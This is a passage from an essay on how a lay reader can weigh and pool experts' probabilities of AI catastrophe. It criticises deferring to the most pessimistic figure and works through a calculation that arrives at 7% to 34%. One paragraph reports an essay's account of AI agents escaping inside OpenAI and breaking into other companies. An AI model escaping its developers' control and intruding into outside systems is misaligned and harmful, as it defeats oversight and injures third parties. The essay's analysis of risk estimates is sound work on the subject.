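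This kind of discount rewards extreme statements. If readers halve every estimate, a researcher who believes 20% and says so moves them only to 10%. To move them to 20%, the researcher would have to say 40%. If readers notice the exaggeration and start dividing by four, the researcher would have to say 80%, and an honest colleague who still says 20% would move them only to 5%.

Giving the researcher's estimate less weight, instead of lowering it, has the same flaw. If the reader gives it a quarter of the weight and gives the rest to her own starting estimate of 2%, an honest estimate of 20% moves her to 6.5%. The researcher would have to claim 74% to move her to 20%.

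People who have discussed this incentive disagree about whether it leads anyone to exaggerate in practice, and people may stop listening to a researcher who exaggerates to 80%. But the reader can't detect such exaggeration, so she should avoid rewarding it. She can decide how much weight to give a person from facts such as employer and career before she looks at their estimate, and then leave the estimate itself unadjusted. She can prefer large anonymous surveys, where one answer can't noticeably change the result. Where she suspects exaggeration, she can use the median.

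## Arguments for trusting only the most pessimistic figure

The reader started with the rule of adopting the highest estimate that anyone credible gives, which is simpler than any kind of pooling. She reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying 95%, but Yampolskiy says 99.99%, so if she took the rule literally, she should have adopted his figure as soon as she heard it. To stay at 95%, she has to explain why Yampolskiy isn't credible, and she can't judge his arguments any better than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

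The rule's answer also depends on the wording of the question. The highest estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is 99.99%, and the highest estimate of the chance that it doesn't is Huang's 100%. A person who applied the rule to both questions would be almost certain of two opposite things, so she has to decide in advance which question to ask.

These faults are serious, but people who lean towards the most worried expert usually have reasons that are better than the rule itself. Four of these reasons deserve a proper reply.

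### The pessimists have thought about it longest

Yudkowsky has worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and a newcomer to any subject usually does well to start with the people who have studied it longest. Even Garfinkel, who criticised Yudkowsky's forecasting record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), agrees that pioneers generally deserve some extra weight.

Being first doesn't make someone the best judge, though, and Garfinkel adds that pioneers can become attached to their theories. Someone who dismissed a theory and later accepted it has at least shown that they can change their mind.

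People with long experience don't all arrive at the same figure, either. Chivers notes that Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, and neither has given an estimate near 95%.

Some people who admire Yudkowsky regret following him so closely. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a researcher recalls giving a long technical explanation in 2016 of why decision theory was worth working on. A more honest answer would have been that Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and the researcher knew some maths. The researcher still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction from AI. But because so many people deferred to him, they all made the same mistake of putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build the technology.

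Wei Dai, who had argued against some of Yudkowsky's strategic choices years earlier, replied that explaining a problem and choosing what to do about it are different skills, and that people had wrongly deferred to Yudkowsky on the second. That exchange was about strategy, and estimating the danger is a third skill. The reader has good reason to let Yudkowsky tell her which dangers to think about, and some reason to give his estimate extra weight, but this argument gives her no reason to rely on it alone.

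### The moderates keep moving towards them

If moderate experts become more worried every few months, it may make sense to adopt the most pessimistic estimate now rather than wait for them to reach it. Christiano is the best recent example of a moderate who has become more worried. He led alignment work at OpenAI, later ran AI safety for the US government, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

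| When | Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover, no deadline | none | 22% |
| 9 September 2026 | loss of control within one year | none | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | loss of control within three years | none | 15% |
| November 2026, lectures | AI takeover within three years | development continues as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | none | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

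The September figures come from a footnote in Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he adds that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. In *Driverless* (2026), Wells reported the coin flip from a series of lectures in Toronto. The last figure is from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

The table appears to show two increases, from 15% to 50% in two months and from 4% to 10%, but the first may not be a real increase. The 15% estimate allows for the possibility that governments or companies slow down, while the 50% estimate assumes that they don't. Someone could hold both opinions if they thought there was at most a 30% chance that development continues at full speed, since 30% of 50% is 15%.

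The second change may be smaller than it looks. In log-odds, his September figure of 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so he could have described it in the same words he used in November. The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) presented the November comparison as an estimate.

Christiano has probably become more worried. He told his Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely. Constantin reports that he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. But much of this is about timing, and in 2023 he had already put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if nobody tried to prevent one.

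The argument from movement relies on a sound principle. If you can foresee that evidence will raise your estimate, you should raise it now. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step model supplied the 1.6% headline, applied this principle to AI in a 2023 essay. He had noticed people becoming much more worried each time a better model came out, although they had expected better models. Carlsmith argues that they should have been more worried beforehand. In general,

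credence now = the average of the credences you might have later, each weighted by its probability

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the average expert estimate will rise from 10% to 30% over the next year, a 40% chance that it will stay at 10%, and a 20% chance that it will fall to 2%. If she trusts the experts to respond sensibly to what they learn, her own estimate should already be 12% + 4% + 0.4%, or 16.4%. To justify an estimate of 95% in this way, she would have to be almost sure that the average will rise to about that level.

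Carlsmith notes that, by the same principle, you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence will later double. If someone at 10% were 60% sure of reaching 20%, the average of her possible later credences would be at least 12%, so 10% would already be too low.

A small rise in a person's risk estimate can still be likely. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2030, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if that happens. Their overall estimate is 8%. It will probably rise to 10%, when someone builds the system, and will otherwise fall to about zero. They would reasonably expect to become more worried.

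Extending the trend in Christiano's estimates ignores the fact that he can extend it too. If his estimate for a single year really rose from 4% to 10% in about ten weeks, the odds rose by a factor of 2.7, and five more such rises would take it to 94% by October 2027. But if he expected to end up at 94%, his estimate would already be far above 10%. To adopt the higher figure today, the reader would have to predict better than he can how he will change his mind. She has some grounds for thinking she can, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress as a group and may be doing so again. That justifies a modest increase, mainly in estimates with early deadlines.

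She should also ask whether experts in general are growing more worried or only the ones she hears about. Suppose that in one year 30 of 100 experts raise their estimates, 30 lower them and 40 leave them unchanged. If newspapers report every increase but only one in ten decreases, she will read about 30 experts growing more worried and three growing less. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #81* (2026), public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Neither event measured what the average expert thinks.

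The evidence on whether experts as a whole are changing their views is mixed. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have both come to expect more from AI by 2040. But the two camps in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after long discussion, and Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed theirs either. A fair test would be to ask the same people the same question about catastrophe a year apart.

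Pessimists can point to events as well as to converts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien, 2026), an essay for the first anniversary of the book of the same name, describes AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were breaking into other companies by July. Such events favour the pessimists only to the extent that they thought them more likely than other people did. If the pessimists had given such incidents a 90% chance and everyone else 60%, a reader who had given the pessimists 10% of the weight should now give them 14%.

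### Follow a whole worldview

A commenter on Garfinkel's essay made a more sophisticated argument for deferring to Yudkowsky. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought it a mistake to borrow experts' answers one question at a time, because the answers depend on one another. A reader who takes one expert's view of how dangerous AI is and another's view of which safety research helps can end up with a plan that both would consider useless. The commenter thought that coherent views of the whole subject were rare, and that it would be better to choose a few, work out what each recommends, and find a compromise.

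This is good advice for action, partly because the recommendations often don't conflict. The reader can easily support a halt to building superhuman AI, as Yudkowsky would recommend, and keep saving for retirement, as a sceptic would.

The commenter's method still doesn't lead to trusting only one person. The commenter gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of only 15% or 20%, and illustrated the method by halving Yudkowsky's confidence and then giving him 30% of the weight. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and everyone else is 10% sure, the result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%.

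A second commenter replied that the weights and credences matter more than this example suggests. If AI has a 99.99% chance of wiping out humanity, a charity that stops a pandemic from doing so makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000, compared with one out of two if AI has a 50% chance. A donor choosing between funding work on pandemics and work on AI needs to know which figure to use.

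Averaging probabilities across worldviews is also coherent. As with the two camps, the linear pool simply weights each worldview's estimate by how likely the reader thinks that worldview is to be right.

### Underestimating extinction is the worse mistake

It seems safer to believe the highest figure, because a reader who worries too much loses some money and sleep, whereas everyone may die if everybody worries too little.

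She should account for the difference between these two mistakes in her decisions, not in her credence. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a precaution would certainly prevent it. At a credence of 5%, the precaution is worth up to 50 units, which is enough to justify paying 30 for it but not 400. Someone who believes 5% but calculates with 95% to be on the safe side would pay 400 for protection worth 50, because she has counted the size of the loss twice, once in the 1,000 and again in the probability.

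Overestimating isn't even reliably cautious. Here is what happens when a safety measure halves the odds of catastrophe:

| Credence before | Credence after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.01 |

The measure is worth more to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% than to someone who puts it at 95%, and at 99.99% it hardly seems worth taking. A person who adopts the highest figure as a precaution may therefore do less about the danger than a person who thinks the outcome is still uncertain.

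Garfinkel lists other harms. Funders and people choosing careers would make worse decisions, many people would suffer from believing they will soon die, and there is a small chance that somebody would do something drastic and harmful because of that belief.

Some decision rules focus on the worst case. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule ignores probabilities, so a person who uses it doesn't need a high estimate, and it has strange implications here. The worst possible result is that everyone dies, whether or not the reader pays into her pension, so maximin gives her no reason to prefer either option. If she breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst results, she should keep paying in, because otherwise she might survive to be old and poor. A government that followed maximin would have to accept almost any hardship to remove a one-in-a-billion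 risk of extinction. But if a pandemic could still kill everyone afterwards, removing that risk would have no benefit under the rule.

A milder rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility, has the reader consider her whole range of credences. She calculates each option's expected result at the credence in that range that is worst for that option, then picks the option with the best result. Suppose her range is 2% to 40%. A precaution that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50 is worth taking, because without it her expected loss could be as high as 20. Paying one unit into the pension is also worthwhile, because it would be worth two at retirement, which gives it an expected value of 1.2 even at 40%.

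This is a respectable way to give pessimists extra influence without requiring her to believe the top of her range. She still has to set the top sensibly, because if she put it at 95%, the pension contribution would be worth only 0.1 in the worst case and she would stop saving.

### What happens to errors when you pick the highest

The highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, even if each expert is unbiased. Suppose seven people have the same information, and random errors scatter their estimates around 10% (log-odds of −2.20) with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. On average, the highest of the seven is 1.35 standard deviations above the middle, which gives log-odds of −2.20 + 1.35 × 1.5 = −0.17, or a probability of about 46%. The lowest is the same distance below the middle in log-odds, at about 1.4%.

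The gap widens as more people speak:

| Number of experts | Typical highest estimate | Typical lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 83% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.09% |

A reader who trusts only the highest figure will become nearly certain of catastrophe just by hearing from enough people, even though nothing about AI changes between the rows. A reader who trusts only the lowest figure will likewise become nearly certain of safety. Under the first rule, another expert can raise the reader's estimate but never lower it, so she can expect it to rise. According to Carlsmith's principle, she should then raise it before hearing from anyone else.

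A pessimist could answer that the estimates differ because some people know more, and the highest may come from the person who knows most. But that person may instead have given the lowest, and the reader can't tell which from the numbers alone. A pessimist might also say that all the experts are too optimistic, but that would be a reason to raise every estimate, not to pick out the highest. If the reader thought the experts' odds were three times too low, she would move the middle of the group from 10% to 25%.

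### When one person is enough

Sometimes it is plainly right to follow one person. If nine people on a platform are guessing when the train leaves and a tenth is holding the timetable, nobody should average the ten answers. An argument for trusting only the most pessimistic expert on AI catastrophe would have to identify a comparable advantage which that expert has over the others.

Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka argued about how much to defer to experts at an effective altruism conference in 2018. Lewis thinks people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of the relevant experts would believe, and should give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone equally well informed. You would barely change your mind if a stranger told you that two hours of searching online had settled whether Iraq had chemical weapons, so Lewis concludes that two hours of your own searching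 should barely change it either.

Habryka accepts much of this in theory but thinks it fails in practice, because people's methods matter more than their number. For the next building, he would trust a modern physicist who has watched only one go up over traditional builders who learned by seeing which structures fell down. Similarly, he would sometimes trust a friend whose reasoning he has seen over professors whose reasoning he hasn't.

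Lewis replied that this should be testable. If some people have such good judgment, they should keep being right in many different areas, and he doesn't usually see public evidence that they are.

Lewis's test is more useful to the reader because she can check predictions but can't tell whether a method in this field is good.

She would need strong evidence to put most of her weight on one expert. Suppose she starts by giving each of ten experts 10% of the weight. To raise one of them to 90%, she needs evidence that is 81 times as likely if that expert is the one to trust, because the odds must move from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. If that expert had given a 60% probability to each outcome that occurred, and the others 50%, she would need about 24 unrelated questions. The four AI results from the tournament amounted to one surprise, and Yudkowsky's record is too disputed to provide that evidence. Nobody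 else in the debate, including the sceptics, has a strong enough record either.

### Fear and relief

A frightening figure is easier to remember than a dull one, so it can seem more common and better supported than it is. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is stronger than the remarks the article quotes. Christiano called a takeover a coin flip only if development continues as fast as possible, and said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die. He also said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the probability of the most likely cause can be well below 50% when there are several causes.

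Feelings can also change when the evidence hasn't. Wells writes that he had been reading about the risks of AI for some time, but that the lectures made them feel more real and urgent. In 2023, Carlsmith saw a picture of 25 AI characters living in a simulated village and felt more strongly that we might be living in a simulation ourselves, although he would have confidently predicted that someone would build such a thing. The danger from AI, by contrast, didn't feel real to him for years, and he now thinks he gave that calm too much weight.

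Taking these beliefs to heart can be harmful. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, is a personal account of the harms as well as the benefits. Its writer describes a period when they came to feel, on a gut level, what they already believed about AI and that they would die, probably much earlier than they would wish. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon told the BBC that some people building AI had looked at rural property. It also cites a September poll in which 17% of American adults thought it almost certain that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity.

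A reader who finds a high estimate distressing is therefore one of many, and she has good reason to look after herself. But her fear, distress or relief at an estimate isn't evidence of whether it is true.

She can easily adjust a rule until it gives the answer she wants, often without noticing. Lewis illustrates this with the question of whether God exists. Most theologians say yes and most philosophers say no, but most philosophers of religion say yes, at least in the United States, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose that specialism. Anyone can choose the group that agrees with them. With AI, she could choose the safety leaders' 25% or the AI researchers' 5% and give a reasonable explanation for either.

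Someone who can't judge the arguments is safer choosing a rule for weighing the estimates before she sees its result. She should write down which event and deadline she cares about, whose estimates count, how much weight each gets and how she will combine them, and only then put in the numbers. She has already seen many of the figures, so her choice can't be completely independent of them, but she can test the rule on a subject that doesn't frighten her. If seven analysts forecast the return on an investment, she wouldn't put her savings into it because of the highest forecast alone, or refuse to consider it because of the lowest.

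## A worked calculation starting from near-certainty

Suppose the reader finished Yudkowsky and Soares's book a month ago, took them to put the probability of catastrophe at 95%, and has held that estimate since. Before looking up more figures, she writes down what she will estimate and how. She will estimate the probability of an AI disaster on roughly the scale of human extinction by 2100, the year most of the surveys used. She will sort the people who have given estimates into groups, take one figure from each group, and pool the figures with equal weights. Then she will vary the weights and the figures and report the range of answers.

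Her starting estimate is high even for a worried person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The median answer before the event for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% band. She leaves the survey out of her calculation because people who choose to attend such an event are neither typical of the public nor experts.

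### Five groups, one figure each

| Group | Figure | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain authors | 95% | everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI; no deadline | 2025 |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | February 2026 |
| AI forecasters (four models) | 12.3% | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | September 2026 |
| Expert panel | 5% | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | May–June 2026 |
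| AI researchers | 5% | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | October 2023 |

Each group gets a single figure because its members share much of their information and because the sizes of the groups are accidental. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the full paper on the AI Impacts survey, reports that 655 researchers answered the version with a 100-year limit. Fifty-nine safety leaders published their answers, and 277 experts answered one of the panel's earlier surveys. If she counted every person and every AI model once, using their group's figure, the average would be 6.4%. The researchers would have about two thirds of the weight, mainly because AI Impacts emailed so many of them.

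With one figure per group, the linear pool is (95 + 25 + 12.3 + 5 + 5) / 5, or 28.5%. The geometric pool averages the log-odds, which are 2.94, −1.10, −1.96, −2.94 and −2.94. Their mean is −1.20, which corresponds to a probability of 23.1%. The median is 12.3%.

She then changes the weight of the near-certain authors and divides the rest equally among the other four groups:

| Weight on the near-certain authors | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
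|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 28.5% | 23.1% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 20.1% | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| 0% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

The two authors account for 19 of the 28.5 percentage points in the equal-weight average, and the other four groups together account for 9.5. A fifth of the weight is generous for two people who share one argument. At the summit of safety leaders, nine of the 59 people, or 15%, gave estimates of 70% or more, so a weight between a tenth and a fifth would roughly match how common such views are among people who work on the problem.

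### Checking the figures that went in

The five groups answered different questions, so she pools the estimates for each event separately to see how much that matters. She still gives the authors a fifth of the weight each time. For extinction or disempowerment, combining their figure with the safety leaders' 25% and the researchers' 5% gives a linear pool of 31%. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, combining it with the AI models' 12.3% and the panel's 5% gives 26%. The authors' figure belongs in both pools because a disaster that quickly killed everyone would also have killed a tenth of humanity.

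If she wants the chance that literally everyone dies, which is the outcome she fears, the only other figures are from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 3% from its experts and 0.38% from its superforecasters. Her pooled estimate is then 20%, and 19 of those 20 points come from the book's two authors. If she gives them a tenth of the weight, the estimate falls to 11%. She has almost nothing except the book to support a high number.

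The 95% estimate is also conditional on somebody building superhuman AI. If she thinks there is an 80% chance of that by 2100, the estimate falls to 76%, and the equal-weight pools fall to 24.7% and 17.4%.

The safety leaders' 25% covers every cause, so she can use the expert panel's answers to estimate AI's share. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the fraction of total global catastrophe risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median was about two thirds if AI progresses rapidly and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Two thirds of 25% is 16.7%, which would lower the linear pool to 26.8%. People who have made careers in AI safety probably attribute more than two thirds of the risk to AI, so the right correction is likely to be smaller.

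### Newer figures

The AI models' weekly forecast goes out of date fastest. Harford gives its 2050 figure as less than 5%, down from 6% when the dashboard launched. He doesn't give a new figure for 2100, but if it fell in proportion, it would be about 10%.

A much larger group of AI models gave the same answer in November. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models one of the AI Impacts questions and got a median of 10.0% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Replacing 12.3% with 10% gives a linear pool of 28.0% and a geometric pool of 22.3%. There is a case for keeping 12.3%, since more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's analysis, a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest.

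It is less clear that AI models should count as a separate group. Kauk thinks their answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their forecasting skill is also open to doubt, since *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that most claims that they match the best humans come from tests on questions whose answers were already known.

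She doesn't have to settle this, because dropping the models only changes the linear pool from 28.5% to 28.3% if she keeps the near-certain authors' weight at a fifth. If she instead gives the remaining four groups equal weight, the pool rises to 32.5%, but only because the near-certain authors now have a quarter of the weight. Whenever she adds or removes a group, she should check how the weight of the most extreme group has changed.

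The researchers' 5% is the oldest figure in the table, and she can't replace it. Grace's 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, and the newer surveys already described contain no probability she can use. A 2025 survey of 21 people at a machine-learning conference found a median of 10%, but that sample is too small to replace one of several hundred.

The survey's history gives some reason to think 5% isn't badly out of date. AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely it was that machines able to do every task better than people would have an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues found a median answer of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer fell from 14% to 9%, even though the year by which researchers gave such machines an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. These results don't show how researchers would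 react to the events of 2026, so she also tries 10%, which raises the linear pool to 29.5%.

### The middle of each group

So far she has taken the median of each group and then averaged across groups. This is a little inconsistent. She averaged probabilities across groups because she can't tell who is right, and she can't tell who is right within a group either.

According to Kauk, the researchers' mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The safety leaders' mean was 34%. If she uses those two means instead of the medians, the equal-weight linear pool is 32.5%. It would probably be higher still if she had a mean for the expert panel, because when most answers are low, a few high ones usually pull the mean above the median.

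Means, though, are more sensitive than medians to careless answers and to wording. The 16.2% mean comes from asking researchers directly about extinction or disempowerment. When they had to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for extremely bad was the 9% mentioned earlier. Using 9% lowers the pooled estimate to 31.1%. She can fairly use either medians or means, but she should choose before she sees how each affects the answer.

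### What it would take to stay above 50%

Turning the question round shows how much she has to believe about the authors to keep a high estimate. Suppose she wants to hold a credence of at least 50%. The average of the other four groups is 11.8%, so if w is the weight on the near-certain authors, she needs

95% × w + 11.8% × (1 − w) = 50%

which gives w = 46%. In a geometric pool, the answer is 43%. Two people would need nearly as much weight as all the safety leaders, AI models, panel experts and researchers put together.

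To justify raising the authors' weight from 20% to 46%, she needs evidence that is about 3.4 times as likely if they are the ones to trust as if they are not. Seven unrelated questions would be enough if the authors had given a 60% probability to each outcome that occurred and everyone else had given 50%. If she had started the authors at 10%, she would need twelve.

A single surprise could bring the authors much closer to that standard. Suppose they had publicly given a 25% chance to some striking development in AI, the other groups had given it 10%, and it happened. The authors' weight would rise from 20% to 38%, and the linear pool from 28.5% to 44%. But Yudkowsky has usually declined to give dated probabilities, and correctly forecasting how fast AI advances would be weak evidence about whether people can control it.

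The other way to reach 50% is for everyone else to become more worried. If the authors get a fifth of the weight, the other four groups would have to average 39%, which is more than three times their present average and well above even the safety leaders' median.

### Rapid progress and superforecasters

Someone who can't judge technical arguments can still see how fast AI is improving, so she may want to use the expert panel's 10% estimate for rapid progress instead of its overall 5%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits what the rapid scenario assumes about mental tasks, but the scenario covers physical tasks too. She would also have to see robots that could match a good plumber or surgeon before counting the scenario as fulfilled.

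Using 10% for the panel raises the linear pool by one percentage point, to 29.5%, and the geometric pool to 25.9%. Each group has a fifth of the weight, so raising any group's estimate by five points adds one point to the linear pool.

Adding a group of superforecasters has a bigger effect. Their most recent published figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2.1%, from the 2022 tournament. With six groups, the linear pool is 24.1%, the geometric pool is 16.2% and the median is 8.7%. Of the 4.4-point drop in the linear pool, 2.8 points come from the near-certain estimate's weight falling from a fifth to a sixth, and 1.6 come from the superforecasters' low forecast.

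| Change to the equal-weight calculation | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 23.1% |
| AI models at 10% | 28.0% | 22.3% |
| Expert panel at 10% (rapid progress) | 29.5% | 25.9% |
| Safety leaders at 16.7% (AI's share only) | 26.8% | 21.4% |
| Authors at 76% (80% chance that anyone builds it) | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| Superforecasters added at 2.1% | 24.1% | 16.2% |
| Authors at 99% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
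| Authors at 99.99% | 29.5% | 51.3% |

In the last row, reading near-certainty as 99.99% is enough by itself to keep the geometric pool above 50%, so she should cap extreme figures at 99% before using geometric pooling.

Apart from that, the weight on the near-certain authors affects the result more than any other figure. Raising it from zero to a fifth moves the linear pool from 11.8% to 28.5%. She could spend weeks finding better numbers for the panel or the AI models and move her answer by only a point or two, so her time is better spent deciding how much weight their book deserves.

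To get a range, she combines the choices that lower the estimate, then those that raise it. For the low end, she leaves the authors out and adds the superforecasters, which gives 9.9% with a linear pool and 7.2% with a geometric pool. For the high end, she keeps the authors' weight at a fifth, uses the means for the safety leaders and researchers, and uses the panel's figure for rapid progress, which gives 33.5%. She writes down "7% to 34%, AI disaster by 2100, calculated December 2026".

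### Mistakes and how they show

The easiest mistake for the reader is to choose a rule because she likes its answer. If she can't explain her choice without mentioning the result, she has made this mistake. People who know the arguments well make it too. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* is by someone who worked through a series of claims about AI risk and arrived at a probability that "seemed far too high". The writer then applied several correction factors, which brought it down to 3.38%. A year later, the writer decided that this method of correction was completely wrong and had cut the estimated risk by more than a factor of ten. The reader could make the same mistake to raise an estimate or to lower it.

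Counting one camp many times is harder to notice, because it feels like doing research. Suppose she has come across the 95% view in the book, two podcasts, a newsletter and conversations with two friends who had read the book. If she counts these as six sources alongside the other four groups, the average is 62%. She can catch herself doing this if her estimate rises when she hears a familiar argument from a new person. She could make the same mistake with the answers of 241 AI models. The middle 90% of those answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, which could look like overwhelming agreement among independent sources, but the models had learned from much the same text.

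A reader can tell she has mixed deadlines when she can't put one date on her answer. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives two estimates in a note. One is Irving's 50%, with no time horizon. The other is a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman says that the assumptions differ. A reader who averaged the estimates anyway would get 60%, with no date by which to judge it right or wrong. If she instead extended the 70% to ten years at a constant yearly risk, she would get 98%, which is near-certainty of extinction based on a formula Williams never used.

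It is also a mistake to read a pooled figure as a measurement. No expert in the table gave the number 28.5%, so she should be suspicious if she finds herself quoting the decimal or saying that experts have calculated a 28.5% risk. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes normally reading the combined forecast on a prediction site and more or less believing it, but failing to find one for existential risk that looked reliable. The decimals are useful for checking the arithmetic, and she should drop them afterwards.

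The last mistake is never updating the estimate, and the usual sign is that the estimate has no date. A reader who did this in 2023 and remembered only the answer would not know which parts of the calculation had since changed.

### When to recalculate

Recalculating every time a frightening story appears would be a mistake too. An individual estimate belongs inside a group. Christiano's growing worry should count for something, but entering him as a sixth group would give one safety researcher as much weight as 59 safety leaders. She can instead calculate what would happen if the whole group had moved with him. Raising the leaders' figure from 25% to 40% would take the linear pool from 28.5% to 31.5%. She can wait for their next survey to find out whether their estimate has risen.

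Small changes in the AI models' forecasts are no reason to recalculate either. Kauk asked every model the same question five times on the same day. Only about half the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between models or their settings, and the rest was chance. The four models on the dashboard do more research before they answer, but a weekly change of one point could still easily be noise. The dashboard also uses whichever eligible models score highest on a capabilities index, so its forecast can change because a new model has joined.

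These events would justify repeating the calculation:

- AI Impacts or someone else publishes a new survey in which hundreds of AI researchers give a probability. This would replace the oldest figure in the table.
- The expert panel answers the catastrophe question again.
- The panel agrees that AI has reached the level described in its rapid scenario, including physical tasks. She would then use 10% for the panel.
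- A group with a good forecasting record sharply revises its estimate.

A sharp revision should affect the weights as well as the figures. If the superforecasters went from 2.1% to 20%, the six-group linear pool would rise by only three points, from 24.1% to 27.1%. But if a cautious group changed its mind after seeing new evidence, she would also have reason to trust the more worried groups more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' most common expectation for AI had already changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" between the panel's first and eighth surveys. That question was about AI's importance, so she would need to see a similar change in their estimates of catastrophe before changing the weights.

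A deadly accident might change the weights less than she expects. In the panel's survey, the median probability of the smaller AI disaster was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If that disaster happened, equal starting weights would move to 47% for the experts and 53% for the superforecasters, who are less worried about extinction.

We would learn far more if somebody built clearly superhuman AI and people were still alive and in control several years later. The near-certain authors gave that outcome about a 5% chance. If the other groups had given it 80%, the near-certain authors' weight would fall from 20% to about 1.5%.
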